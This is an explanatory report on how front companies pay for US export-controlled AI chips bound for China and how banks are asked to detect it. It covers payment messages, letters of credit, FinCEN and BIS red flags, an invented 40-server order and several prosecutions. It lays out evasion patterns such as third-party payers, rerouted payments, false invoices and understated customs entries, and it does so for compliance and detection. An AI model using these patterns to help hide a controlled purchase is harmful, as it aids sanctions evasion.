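# How front companies pay for export-controlled chips, and how banks are asked to detect it

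## What can a bank see of a chip purchase?

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI processors, and servers containing them, to China. Some Chinese buyers get the chips through front companies, which buy in their own name for a hidden buyer who could not lawfully buy them. A single server can cost several hundred thousand dollars, and sellers generally want to be paid by bank transfer. Banks therefore handle the payments for most of these purchases, and US agencies have asked them to watch for signs of evasion. How well banks can detect it depends on what they learn from each payment, which is usually little.

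Two US agencies ask banks to help detect these purchases. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on which goods may leave the United States, where they may go afterwards and who may have them. It decides licence applications, keeps the Entity List of foreign parties to whom specified exports need a licence, and fines companies that break the rules, by up to twice the value of the goods. In February 2026, according to BIS's *News and Updates*, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping about $126 million of chipmaking equipment through Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, does not regulate chip exports. It collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other financial firms, which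 investigators can search. Since June 2022 the two agencies have also written jointly to banks, at first about goods bound for Russia and later about the rest of the world.

### Which chips need a licence

Whether a chip sale needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, and where the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent are. As of December 2026, the controlled chips need a licence for China (including Hong Kong), Macau and a longer list of other countries. They also need one for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the buyer itself is located. BIS confirmed this second rule in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Wise's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, a note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. A sale to a Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Jakarta therefore needs a licence, just as a sale to the parent does.

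BIS presumes it will deny export licenses for most of these chips. The main exception took effect on 15 January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved a middle tier of chips to case-by-case review. The tier covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 (a BIS score that combines how many operations a chip performs per second with the size of the numbers it handles) and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are in this tier. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay US customers' orders and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and an independent US laboratory must test samples before export.

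This permission covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. The presumption of refusal still applies when a firm in a third country wants to send the same chip on to China, or when a Chinese-owned firm elsewhere wants to buy it. An H200 can therefore go lawfully from California to Shenzhen under a licence, but a Malaysian trader would very probably never get a licence to forward one to the same customer.

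The licensed trade has still been large. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, cite licensing data released by a House committee showing that by May 2026 the US government had approved 272,000 chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, including 150,000 for Tencent. Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it no longer ships these products there, as Financial Express reported in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). A Chinese company's payment for AI chips is therefore not in itself evidence of a crime. Some of these sales are licensed, but the exporter holds the licence, not the bank.

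The licence requirement reached Southeast Asia only last month, in a rule BIS published on 19 November 2026. BIS presents the rule mainly as a measure against remote access, meaning Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad, but it also adds destinations. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for certain US-related parties, and so do exports to the United Arab Emirates unless only preapproved entities take part. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS judged the first five countries to carry an unacceptable risk that chips would be diverted. Before 19 November, a Singapore firm with no Chinese parent could generally buy controlled chips without a licence, as long as the seller did not know of a forbidden use or user. A bank that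 learns its customer in Singapore is buying such chips can now ask whether the purchase has a licence or falls under an exception.

Another licence requirement covers data centres in any country that supply more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 570 chips at the H200 tier's performance limit.

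The November rule addresses an older provision that requires a licence for advanced chips sent "for" a company headquartered in China. Some exporters had taken this to mean chips sent to such a company. BIS now states that the provision has always also covered cases where the Chinese company "was the purchaser in the transaction (directly or indirectly)", as Holland & Knight quote the rule's preamble. Servers that never leave a data hall in Johor may therefore have needed a licence because of who was buying them. The seller's shipping records will not settle who the buyer was, but bank records might, since they can show whose money paid for the servers.

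### The path of one payment

Suppose a trading company in Kuala Lumpur orders ten AI servers from a dealer in California for $3 million. The dealer sends an invoice with its account details, and the trading company tells its bank to pay.

The Malaysian bank takes the sum from its customer's account. It probably has no account at the US central bank, so it cannot deliver dollars in America directly. It keeps a dollar balance with a large New York bank that serves as its correspondent, a bank that passes on payments for other banks. It sends the correspondent an instruction over SWIFT, a network that banks own jointly and that carries messages, not money. The correspondent deducts $3 million from the Malaysian bank's balance and forwards the sum over a US payment system to the dealer's bank, which credits the dealer. If the dealer also banks with the correspondent, the correspondent makes this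 last transfer in its own books. Many payments go through in a few hours, and software handles most of the steps.

The short message sent along this chain gives the payer's name, address and account number, the payee's name and account, the bank codes, and the currency, amount and date. US rules require banks to pass on the payer's details for transfers of $3,000 or more. The message also has a free-text memo of up to about 140 characters, which payers use to help the payee match the money to a bill. It tends to hold an invoice number, sometimes with a word or two such as "server equipment".

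The payment message has no field for the chip model, the delivery address or the end user (whoever will run the machines). It normally carries no licence number or HS code, the international customs number for a type of goods. The newer message format that banks now use for cross-border payments has an optional field for an "ultimate debtor", the party on whose behalf the payer is paying. But the payer has to supply that name, and a front company exists to keep it out of the transaction.

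A payment message leaves out most of the facts that decide whether a chip sale is legal. A $3 million transfer from Kuala Lumpur to California with an invoice number in the memo would look the same whether it paid for ordinary office servers that need no licence, AI servers sold under a licence, or AI servers that will be in Shenzhen within a month.

Of the banks along the chain, the Malaysian bank can see the most. It opened the trading company's account, so it should have the company's registration papers, its owners' names and some description of its business. It can see money arrive as well as leave. If a hidden buyer funded the purchase with an earlier transfer into that account, the Malaysian bank is the one that saw it.

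The correspondent bank in New York sees the payment message and any other payments it has processed under the same names. Neither company is its customer. It can ask the Malaysian bank questions, but it has to rely on the answers.

The dealer's bank knows the dealer well but barely knows the buyer, and it expects a server dealer to receive large foreign payments for servers. The dealer has the order, the exact configuration, the delivery address and perhaps a signed statement about the end user, but it does not know how the trading company got $3 million. Nobody holds all of these records while the payment is moving, though investigators can put them together afterwards.

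### Open account and letters of credit

The purchase in Kuala Lumpur is an example of open account trade, in which the buyer pays the seller by ordinary bank transfer and no bank checks shipping documents. Trade bankers often use the term only for sales where the goods go first and payment follows some weeks later, and call the reverse "cash in advance". The seller carries the risk only when the goods go first, but to the banks both kinds of sale look like the transfer just described.

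A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the seller once the bank receives specified shipping documents. Companies use it when neither side trusts the other to go first. The buyer asks its bank to issue the letter, which sets out the goods, the price, the latest shipping date and the documents the seller must produce. The seller ships the goods and presents the documents, usually through its own bank. Bank staff compare the documents with the terms of the letter, and if they match, the issuing bank pays.

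The papers typically include a commercial invoice, a packing list and a transport document such as an air waybill. They show a bank the description of the goods, the quantity, the unit price, the place of delivery and the name of the consignee (the party due to receive the shipment). This is much of the information missing from the payment message. If the invoice gives a part number, a bank could even work out which chip was inside the server, provided its staff knew what the number meant.

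Still, under the standard rules for letters of credit, the bank checks documents rather than goods, so it learns only what the documents contain. These may not identify the end user either. A 2023 notice from FinCEN and BIS to US financial institutions, *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security*, lists as a warning sign a letter of credit that consigns the goods to the issuing bank, together with an invoice that does not name the actual end user.

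Letters of credit also cover a minority of trade. Trade-finance specialists usually say that around 80 percent of world trade runs on open account. That is a long-standing rule of thumb, not a measured statistic, and the share for AI servers could well differ. If the 80 percent figure is roughly right, banks have no reason to look at the invoice or waybill for most cross-border sales unless something about the payment prompts them to ask.

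### Where the agencies expect banks to look

The first joint alert from FinCEN and BIS, in June 2022, listed three places where a financial institution may come across useful information. The alert concerned Russia, but this guidance applies to chips as well.

A bank that has lent money against an export sale may hold paperwork from the exporter, such as export documents and end-use certificates, in which the buyer declares who will use the goods and for what. A bank that handles a letter of credit sees a fuller set of documents. Banks also see the payment orders they receive or pass on as intermediaries, which name the other parties to the transaction.

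Only the last of these is available in nearly every case. End-use certificates are useful, but they are the buyer's own statements, which are in doubt when the buyer may be a front company. In their 2023 notice, FinCEN and BIS add contracts to the list of useful documents and ask institutions to review any descriptions of goods they can get, with AI chips and graphics processors among the technologies to look for. In an open-account sale, the only description available is usually the payment's memo line.

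Banks and other US financial institutions must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction involves illegal funds, lacks an apparent lawful purpose, or uses the institution to facilitate a crime, including export-control evasion. A SAR is a lead for investigators, not an accusation. It is confidential, and the bank may not tell the customer that it exists.

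Banks must generally report suspicious payments of $5,000 or more, whether attempted or completed. The bank must keep a copy of the report and its supporting documents for five years and give them to FinCEN or the police on request. Filing a report does not stop the payment. Whether the bank should refuse the payment, and whether it breaks the law by letting it through, are separate questions that depend on what the bank knew.

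In the Kuala Lumpur example, the correspondent bank in New York and the dealer's bank must file. The Malaysian bank, which has the customer's records and saw the money come in, reports its suspicions to the Malaysian authorities.

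## How do front companies pay for controlled chips?

In May 2023, FinCEN and BIS issued a joint alert to banks describing how front companies pay for goods bound for Russia. A Russian procurement agent uses a front company outside Russia to order goods from a legitimate supplier. The front company pays from a bank account also outside Russia, and the money may reach the supplier through a US correspondent bank. The front company then sends the goods to Russia, often through a country with looser controls, as Global Trade Review reported in *US government warns trade finance lenders over breaches of Russia export controls*. The supplier therefore sells to a foreign company, and the correspondent bank handles a dollar payment between two non-Russian companies.

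Chinese chip buyers use the same chain for a different reason. By 2023 sanctions had cut many Russian banks off from the dollar system, so a Russian buyer often could not pay an American supplier directly, even for harmless goods. Most Chinese banks can still send dollars. If a hidden buyer in Shenzhen paid a California dealer for AI servers, the money would probably arrive, but the dealer and its bank would see a Chinese payer for goods that need a licence for China. Paying through a front company keeps the Chinese buyer's name off the payment.

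### An account in a third country

In the simplest arrangement, the front pays for the chips from its own account in the country where it does business. The dealer sees nothing odd because the same company places the order and pays for it. This hides whose money it is, but the front's account shows a sum arriving from another company and about the same amount going to the dealer a few days later.

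The company itself may also look suspicious. In September 2026, FinCEN issued an alert about front companies that buy aircraft parts for Iran. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN's Iranian Aviation Alert*, it told banks to watch for recently formed technology, aviation or logistics companies that have opaque ownership and little online presence, are located in countries through which goods often reach Iran, and make large purchases from American or other Western firms. Other warning signs are a residential address, owners linked to an unusual number of other companies, and similar companies that appeared at the same address around the same time.

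Many legitimate AI companies fit most of this description. A cloud business that started in Johor last year and spent its investors' money on servers would be a new company with a sparse website and one very large purchase. Data-centre developers often set up a separate company for each site so that a lender can take security over that site alone, which creates several similar companies with the same owners and address.

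BIS's advice to chip sellers has the same difficulty. *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists red flags, circumstances that should prompt a closer look. One is a customer that had never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. Much of the world's spending on AI data centres came after that date, so many lawful buyers have no earlier purchases either.

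The origin of the money is a better test. A start-up can show its bank an investment agreement, a loan or customer contracts, which should account for the money it received before the purchase. A front may have such papers too, but someone has to make up the business they describe.

The 2023 alert also warned of procurement agents who set up several shell companies and order small amounts to attract less attention, according to Money Laundering Watch, a blog by the law firm Ballard Spahr. Even a small order of AI servers costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a bank that has one of these companies as a customer sees only that company's payments. A distributor that buys from several dealers because none of them has enough stock produces a similar series of payments.

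The country of the account also matters. In their November 2023 notice, FinCEN and BIS warn of payments from companies at potential transshipment points, countries that goods pass through on the way to a hidden or forbidden destination. These countries vary with the goods. For equipment bound for Russia, the agencies' examples in 2023 included China, Armenia, Turkey and Uzbekistan. For AI chips, China is the destination, and the countries of concern include Malaysia, Singapore and the three others to which BIS extended the licence requirement in its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

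A payment from a country such as Singapore or Malaysia can hide where the goods will end up, and the only sign of this in the payment is the payer's address. The address is very weak evidence, because both countries have many lawful data centres and multinational companies often run their purchasing for the whole region from Singapore. A bank could not practically query every payment from these countries to an American electronics supplier.

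FinCEN and BIS say that no single financial red flag is necessarily a sign of wrongdoing. One red flag in their notice is an open-account payment that involves a known transshipment point, has a memo naming a controlled technology, or both. A memo reading "GPU servers" would qualify. If the memo contains only an invoice number, the bank can judge the payment against this red flag only by the country involved.

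### When another company pays

Sometimes a company that is neither the buyer nor the user of the goods pays for them. According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the June 2022 alert lists payments from companies that have no other part in the transaction and are based in third countries that are potential transshipment points.

When a third party pays for a front company's order, the front's bank never sees the payment, because it does not touch the front's account. The payer's bank sees its customer paying an American dealer and may assume that the customer is the buyer. The name on the payment differs from the name on the invoice. The dealer's accounts staff will normally notice this when they match the payment to the invoice, but the dealer's bank usually has no invoice to compare.

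Lawful distributors also have other companies pay their bills. A group with subsidiaries in eight countries will often keep most of its dollars in a single treasury company. This lets the group hold a smaller total cash reserve, exchange currency in bulk, and have one small team control the large payments, which makes fraud harder. For example, the Kuala Lumpur subsidiary orders servers, the treasury company in Singapore pays for them, and the two settle the debt in the group's books. Bankers call this payment "on behalf of" another company. The newer message format has an optional "ultimate debtor" field for such payments. An honest treasury has no reason to leave it blank, though some will do so out of habit.

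Financing companies are another common source of money. A server distributor earns a thin margin on expensive goods and may have to pay its supplier weeks before its customer pays. Few distributors can spare $12 million for that long. A financing company can pay the supplier and collect from the distributor later, with interest. It usually prefers to pay the supplier directly, because a borrower could spend the cash on something else. In a lease, the leasing company buys the machines and rents them to whoever runs them, so the payer legally owns equipment it doesn't operate.

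In other cases the distributor's customer pays the supplier directly, so the distributor doesn't have to borrow. A company in a country that rations dollars may also ask an affiliate or agent abroad to pay, because the affiliate already has dollars. Some of these arrangements break local currency rules and can amount to underground banking, though they have nothing to do with chips.

A third party with a legitimate reason to pay can normally produce a document that predates the payment, such as a loan contract, a lease or an agreement between two companies in a group. A financing company will usually also have checked the borrower's accounts and taken some security over the servers. If the only explanation is a letter written after the dealer asked, the dealer and its bank have much more reason to worry. But they have to ask, and it is easy not to question an unusual payer when the payment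 has arrived in full.

### A payment that changes course

FinCEN and BIS also warn of last-minute changes in routing, when a payment scheduled to come from a country of concern comes through a different country or company instead. For example, a dealer might quote a price to a company in Shenzhen and mention that the sale will need a licence. The company stops replying, and a few days later a Singapore firm offers to pay for the same machines.

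The new route hides the Shenzhen company's involvement, which the first plan had already revealed. This pattern therefore leaves stronger evidence than the others, but only those who saw the first plan have it. The dealer has the emails and the original quotation. A bank may have evidence if it rejected an earlier payment or received an application for a letter of credit that named the Shenzhen company. The message for the final transfer names the Singapore firm but does not mention Shenzhen.

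BIS gives a last-minute change of payment route much more weight than most red flags. *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) includes it among four examples of red flags that show a high probability of evasion. Overpayment and payment from a transshipment point appear on the agencies' longer list but not among these four. BIS does not expect banks to catch the change before the money moves. If a bank finds such a change afterwards and cannot resolve the red flag, BIS recommends that it refrain from further transactions with the parties.

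A buyer may have innocent reasons to reroute a payment, even late in a purchase. Chinese banks must check the documents behind large transfers abroad, so a buyer in a hurry may pay from a subsidiary that already has dollars outside China. A bank may have closed the buyer's account, or refused the transfer out of general caution about Chinese technology companies. The buyer may have moved its treasury department. Since January, a Chinese company could also have switched payment for a licensed purchase of H200 chips to its Singapore office.

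A licence should settle the question in that last case, but BIS does not confirm to third parties that a licence exists. It tells banks to get a copy from the customer, but customers can forge copies. According to National Law Review, FinCEN's September alert mentions false BIS licences among the papers that Iranian procurement networks have used. If the customer also supplies the application number, the bank can look up the application's status in BIS's online tracking system, which is harder to fake.

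### Prices and descriptions

A buyer who cannot legally buy controlled chips has fewer sellers to choose from and may offer them more money. FinCEN and BIS therefore list a customer significantly overpaying, compared with known market prices, as a red flag. The extra money may reward the seller for not asking questions, or cover a middleman's commission that the parties don't want on a separate invoice.

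A bank needs the unit price to notice an overpayment, but the payment message shows only the total. A $3 million transfer could be for ten servers at $300,000 or six at $500,000. Even with the invoice, the bank would need to know what the server should cost. Prices for AI servers vary with the number and model of the processors, the memory, the networking and the support contract, and buyers pay more for quick delivery when supplies are short. A dealer can judge whether $500,000 is far too much for a given configuration, but hardly anyone in a bank's payments department could.

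The premium may also appear elsewhere in the chain. If the front pays the dealer the ordinary price and charges the hidden buyer a third more, the dealer and its bank see a normal sale. Only the front's own bank sees $400,000 arrive for every $300,000 that leaves. An ordinary distributor also takes in more than it pays out, though a third would be a very large markup on hardware.

In mismatched invoicing, the price, goods or parties on an invoice do not match the shipment or the payment. Customs officers decide which shipments to inspect partly by description, HS code and declared value. An entry for low-value "computer parts" gives them little reason to open a crate and hides that the goods are complete AI servers that need a licence. The evidence is the gap between the payment in the bank's records and the value declared to customs.

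Such a gap often has a lawful cause. The payment may include installation, software and three years of support, while the customs value covers only the hardware. One payment may cover several shipments. Racks, cables and chassis often travel separately from the processor boards, so "computer parts" may accurately describe one crate in a large, lawful order. Companies in the same group can also sell to one another at prices that differ from the market price, within tax rules.

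Banks seem to rarely identify trade-based money laundering, which means moving criminal money through the sale of goods, often at false prices or under false descriptions. Global Trade Review's *US fires warning over Mexican cartels, Chinese money laundering networks* describes FinCEN's analysis of more than 135,000 suspicious activity reports, covering more than $300 billion, that banks and other firms filed between 2020 and 2024. Only 512 of the reports cited trade-based money laundering, or about 0.4 percent of the reports and about 3 percent of the money.

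The 512 reports totalled nearly $10 billion, or close to $20 million each, compared with a little over $2 million for the average report. Perhaps banks look closely at the trade behind a payment mainly when the sums are very large. These figures concern Chinese networks that launder money for Mexican drug cartels, so they are only a rough guide to payments for chips. FinCEN also found other cases that involved trade the bank had not mentioned, so banks had seen more trade-related payments than they recognised.

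### Goods consigned to a bank

The agencies warn about letters of credit in which the goods are consigned to the issuing bank and the invoice does not name an end user. Consigning goods to the issuing bank is an ordinary practice. The bank has to pay for the goods even if its own customer later fails to repay it, so it may require the transport document to name it as consignee. The carrier then releases the cargo only with the bank's permission.

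Naming the bank as consignee is especially useful for air freight, which is how expensive servers usually travel. A sea shipment can move under a bill of lading, a document whose holder can claim the cargo, so the bank can keep control by holding it. Under an air waybill, the carrier delivers to the named consignee regardless of who holds the document, so the bank can control the goods by being that consignee.

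As a side effect, a customs officer or compliance clerk who checks the box for the recipient finds the name of a bank. If the invoice names only a trading company, the papers may not identify who will run the machines. BIS's 2025 guidance tells chip sellers to question consignees whose business would not require a large quantity of advanced chips, such as financial institutions, mail centres and freight forwarders.

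A waybill often names a "notify party", the company the carrier contacts when the cargo lands, and the bank can ask where the servers will go from there. The issuing bank is in a good position to ask, because before promising to pay $12 million for a new customer, it would normally demand cash or other security and would have to ask where that came from. A front therefore has to tell its bank much more to get a letter of credit than to send a transfer. Because of this and the general preference for open account, fronts probably use letters of credit for few of their chip purchases.

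### An invented order for 40 servers

"Every export – every single one – has a related financial transaction," BIS said when it released its 2024 guidance to banks, as quoted by the law firm MassPoint. An export can involve several payments, from different companies through different banks. The following invented example has two.

In spring 2026 the Kuala Lumpur trading company from the earlier example, now acting as a front for a buyer in Shenzhen, orders 40 AI servers from the dealer in California for $300,000 each, or $12 million in total. The front pays a 30 percent deposit of $3.6 million from its Malaysian account, which received $3.7 million two days earlier from a company its bank does not know. Before the servers ship, a Hong Kong trader that is neither the buyer nor the user pays the remaining $8.4 million. The dealer sends the servers to a warehouse near Kuala Lumpur. A month later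 a freight company takes them to Hong Kong, where they are declared to customs as "computer parts" worth $2.4 million.

| Who | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The dealer | The order, the configuration, the delivery address and the names of both payers | Who funded the deposit, and where the servers went next |
| The dealer's bank | That $3.6 million came from Malaysia and $8.4 million from Hong Kong | What the dealer sold, and to whom |
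| The correspondent bank | The names, amounts and memo of each payment it passed on | Anything about the order or the delivery |
| The front's bank | The front's registered owners, and the money that entered and left its account | Who paid the balance, and where the servers went |

Suppose a front pays a $3.6 million deposit with the memo "30% deposit, inv. 1187". Its bank could work out that the whole order cost $12 million and that another $8.4 million was due. The front never pays that balance from the account. The missing payment is a useful clue, but monitoring software mostly examines payments that were made, and few banks would look for one that wasn't.

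The two transfers start at different banks, so they may pass through different correspondents in New York. Each correspondent would then see one ordinary payment to a server dealer. If the same correspondent handles both, it would see two payers, one payee and perhaps the same invoice number, but it could connect the payments only if someone searched for a link. The dealer's bank receives both payments in any case and could make the same connection, but it routinely sees the dealer receive deposits and balances.

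The dealer has the order and both payers' names, so it knows without searching that a company outside the contract has paid 70 percent of the price. But it has already been paid in full and has little wish to find a problem. Dealers do not have to file SARs. They may send BIS a tip, and they must not go ahead if they have knowledge of a violation, but BIS's advice to chip sellers barely covers who pays. None of the eleven new red flags in the 2025 guidance concerns the payer or the method of payment. BIS suggests that sellers record each customer's role as purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user, but the dealer could record all of this truthfully without mentioning the Hong Kong trader.

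The table leaves out two other records. The Hong Kong trader's bank knows the trader's usual business and might wonder why, for instance, a kitchenware wholesaler is paying $8.4 million to a server dealer. Hong Kong customs has an entry that values each server at $60,000, a fifth of the true price, but no record of the payments.

The example is set in the spring because the November rule would now require a licence for the shipment to Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement also covers transfers within the country, so passing the servers to another Malaysian company would generally need a licence too.

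The same order would be lawful if a few facts were different. The Hong Kong payer could be the finance arm of the trading company's Malaysian group, the first $3.7 million could be a shareholder's loan, and the servers could stay in a data hall outside Kuala Lumpur. On the day the dealer shipped the servers, the payment messages at its bank and the correspondent bank might still be identical to those in the invented case.

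## What do the chip prosecutions show about payments?

Court papers give the most complete public account of how front companies paid for chips, because investigators can demand records that the dealer, the front company and their banks hold separately. The account still has gaps, since prosecutors have to prove an illegal export and often don't need to explain where the buyer's money came from.

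Since August 2025, US prosecutors have announced at least six cases over AI chips or servers bound for China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counted five, with 14 defendants, as of 1 December 2026. That count fits the cases in Florida, Texas, New York and Georgia plus the newer of two in Los Angeles, and the older Los Angeles case is the sixth.

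Prosecutors have mostly published allegations. A criminal complaint is an agent's sworn statement of the grounds for an arrest, and an indictment is a charge that a grand jury has approved after hearing only the prosecution. Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in Texas, and Willy Sun pleaded guilty in New York. EconoTimes mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but doesn't identify the cases.

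### Wires from China

In November 2025 prosecutors in Tampa charged four people with exporting Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned a Tampa company called Janford Realtor, which never took part in a property deal. They allegedly used it as a front to buy 400 A100 chips, which reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped two more exports, the first of ten supercomputers containing H100 chips and the second of 50 H200 chips.

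Prosecutors allege that the conspirators received more than $3.89 million in wires from China to fund the scheme. One supplier was Brian Raymond of Alabama, the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips, according to Fortune's (2025) report on the indictment. In *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, Maruccia writes that Raymond's company received $2 million from Janford, and that wires originating in China paid Raymond and other sellers. Some of the Chinese money may therefore have gone directly to suppliers, or all of it may have passed through Janford first.

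The payment's route determined what Raymond's bank could see. With a wire from China, the bank would have seen a Chinese company paying an American chip distributor. If the money went through Janford, the bank saw a domestic transfer from Florida to Alabama, and the only odd thing was that a realtor was buying electronics.

Janford's own bank was better placed to notice a problem, because it could compare the payments with the business its customer had described. Large wires from China to a Florida property company are not surprising in themselves, since foreigners buy homes there. But a realtor's money should then go to people selling houses, and $2 million of this allegedly went to an electronics firm. The bank could have spotted that without knowing anything about chips. Still, $3.89 million over two years is a modest sum for a property company, and a bank could easily have missed the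 mismatch.

All four defendants are charged with conspiracy to commit money laundering. Ho faces nine further money-laundering counts and Raymond seven, and each count carries up to 20 years in prison. The US statute covers disguising the proceeds of a crime, and also sending money into the country to promote certain crimes, including smuggling, even if the money is clean. Prosecutors are probably relying on that second provision, because the wires paid for exports that had not yet happened. The government is also seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s. On 1 December, EconoTimes still described the case as allegations.

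The older Los Angeles case shows a different mismatch, between the companies ALX Solutions shipped to and the companies that paid it. In August 2025 agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX in El Monte, California. The company began business shortly after the chip controls took effect. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, ALX made at least 21 shipments to freight and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of those companies paid ALX, which instead received money from firms in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024.

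ALX presumably looked to its bank like one of thousands of small Californian exporters with Chinese customers. The evidence against ALX was that the companies paying for the goods were not the ones receiving them. An investigator with export records could establish that quickly, but the bank would have had to ask for shipping documents and compare the names with those on the payments.

The complaint charged Geng and Yang with an export violation. The Justice Department mentioned no money-laundering count and gave no total for the payments, but valued the chips at tens of millions of dollars. In June 2026 a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). This sentence probably belongs to the ALX case, because the same US attorney's office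 announced it.

### Hao Global's $50 million

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in Texas on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, the Justice Department's announcement of the Operation Gatekeeper investigation. The company had been dormant since 2014. In October 2024 it became active again and agreed to buy 3,872 H100 and 3,160 H200 chips for $160,815,000, as Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reported.

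Hao Global paid $53 million to a supplier in North Carolina, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The $160 million in most headlines includes chips that Hsu only tried to buy or export.

Over the same months the company received more than $50 million by wire, so nearly all the money it paid out had come from others. The Justice Department says these wires "originated from" China, though most of the money seems to have reached Texas indirectly. Click2Houston lists senders in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and China, and reports that the money often passed through several countries before it reached Hao Global's US accounts. At a news conference covered by KEDT (2025), a Texas public radio station, US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei said the senders "tied back to China"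 and included a Hong Kong logistics company.

Only one direct payment has a stated amount. In *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), an affidavit against another defendant in the investigation, BIS special agent Tyler Fox describes a "Houston Company-1" whose dates, goods and suppliers fit those of Hao Global. Houston Company-1 received at least $1.5 million directly from the Hong Kong logistics company, and other money indirectly from Chinese companies, partly through front companies. Fox puts its purchases from one US supplier at $60 million or more, slightly above the $53 million in press reports, perhaps because the two figures count different orders or dates.

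Of the companies in these cases, Hao Global probably looked the strangest to its own bank. Ganjei described the firm as having "virtually no assets or resources", yet in about seven months its account took in more than $50 million from companies in at least four countries and sent a similar amount to a hardware supplier. A reseller that had just found customers in Asia might have had similar account activity, but it could have shown the bank its customer contracts. It is not public whether the bank filed a SAR.

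The supplier's bank had much less evidence to work with. It received domestic wires from a Texas company for computer hardware, and nobody needs a licence to sell H100s to a Texas buyer who will keep them in the United States.

The Justice Department announced no money-laundering count in any of the Gatekeeper cases, although the charges included more than $50 million in foreign wires. Agents also seized chips worth more than $50 million in the wider operation. Hsu's sentencing was set for 18 February 2026, and Hao Global faced a fine of up to twice the gross gain from the offence.

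### An invoice on request

The affidavit that mentions the Houston company concerns Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. Prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to break export controls and Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, with conspiring to smuggle. Both have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston, according to The Wire China.

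Fox describes one payment step by step. In May 2025 BIS removed relabelled Nvidia chips from a warehouse in New Jersey, and it later valued them, along with other equipment, at about $30 million. The people expecting the chips believed that an undercover agent had stolen them. One of them offered the agent $1 million for their return, payable to a Houston bank account that the US government had set up. He said the money would come from a company in the United States and asked the agent to send that company a fictitious invoice to justify the payment. The $1 million arrived on 27 May, after inspectors had counted the chips.

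To the sending bank, this looked like an American company paying a bill to an account in Texas. If the bank had asked for supporting documents, its customer might well have had an invoice to show. Requesting a false invoice took a single message, which is a good reason not to treat an invoice as proof of what a payment bought.

The affidavit also includes invoices that may never have been paid. A Colorado company appeared on export filings as the seller of goods going to Canada and Hong Kong, including 23 "Sandkyan Adapter Groups", which agents believe were Nvidia chips under an invented brand name. The company's address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it, and agents could not identify a valid bank account for it. If the Hong Kong buyer paid anyone for those goods, it probably paid someone other than the seller on the invoice.

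Payment records also worried the people under investigation. After BIS detained the goods, Yuan and two colleagues in a group chat received a document discussing which company to present as the seller. One option was a Singapore firm that, according to Fox, had bought a separate batch of 85 A100 chips for about $663,000 from a Massachusetts retailer. The document warned that naming this firm might lead BIS to its records in "the bank SWIFT system". The alternative was a second Colorado company, a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS".

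BIS had asked for the invoice and proof of payment. Yuan pointed out to a colleague that if his own company posed as the customer, the dates on some of the documents would be wrong. Someone could write a purchase order afterwards, but the bank would already have a record of who paid and when.

### Shipping companies that bought servers

The newest US case is against Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer in City of Industry, California. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced a three-count indictment, which alleges conspiracy to launder money, conspiracy to violate export controls, and smuggling. Lui is presumed innocent.

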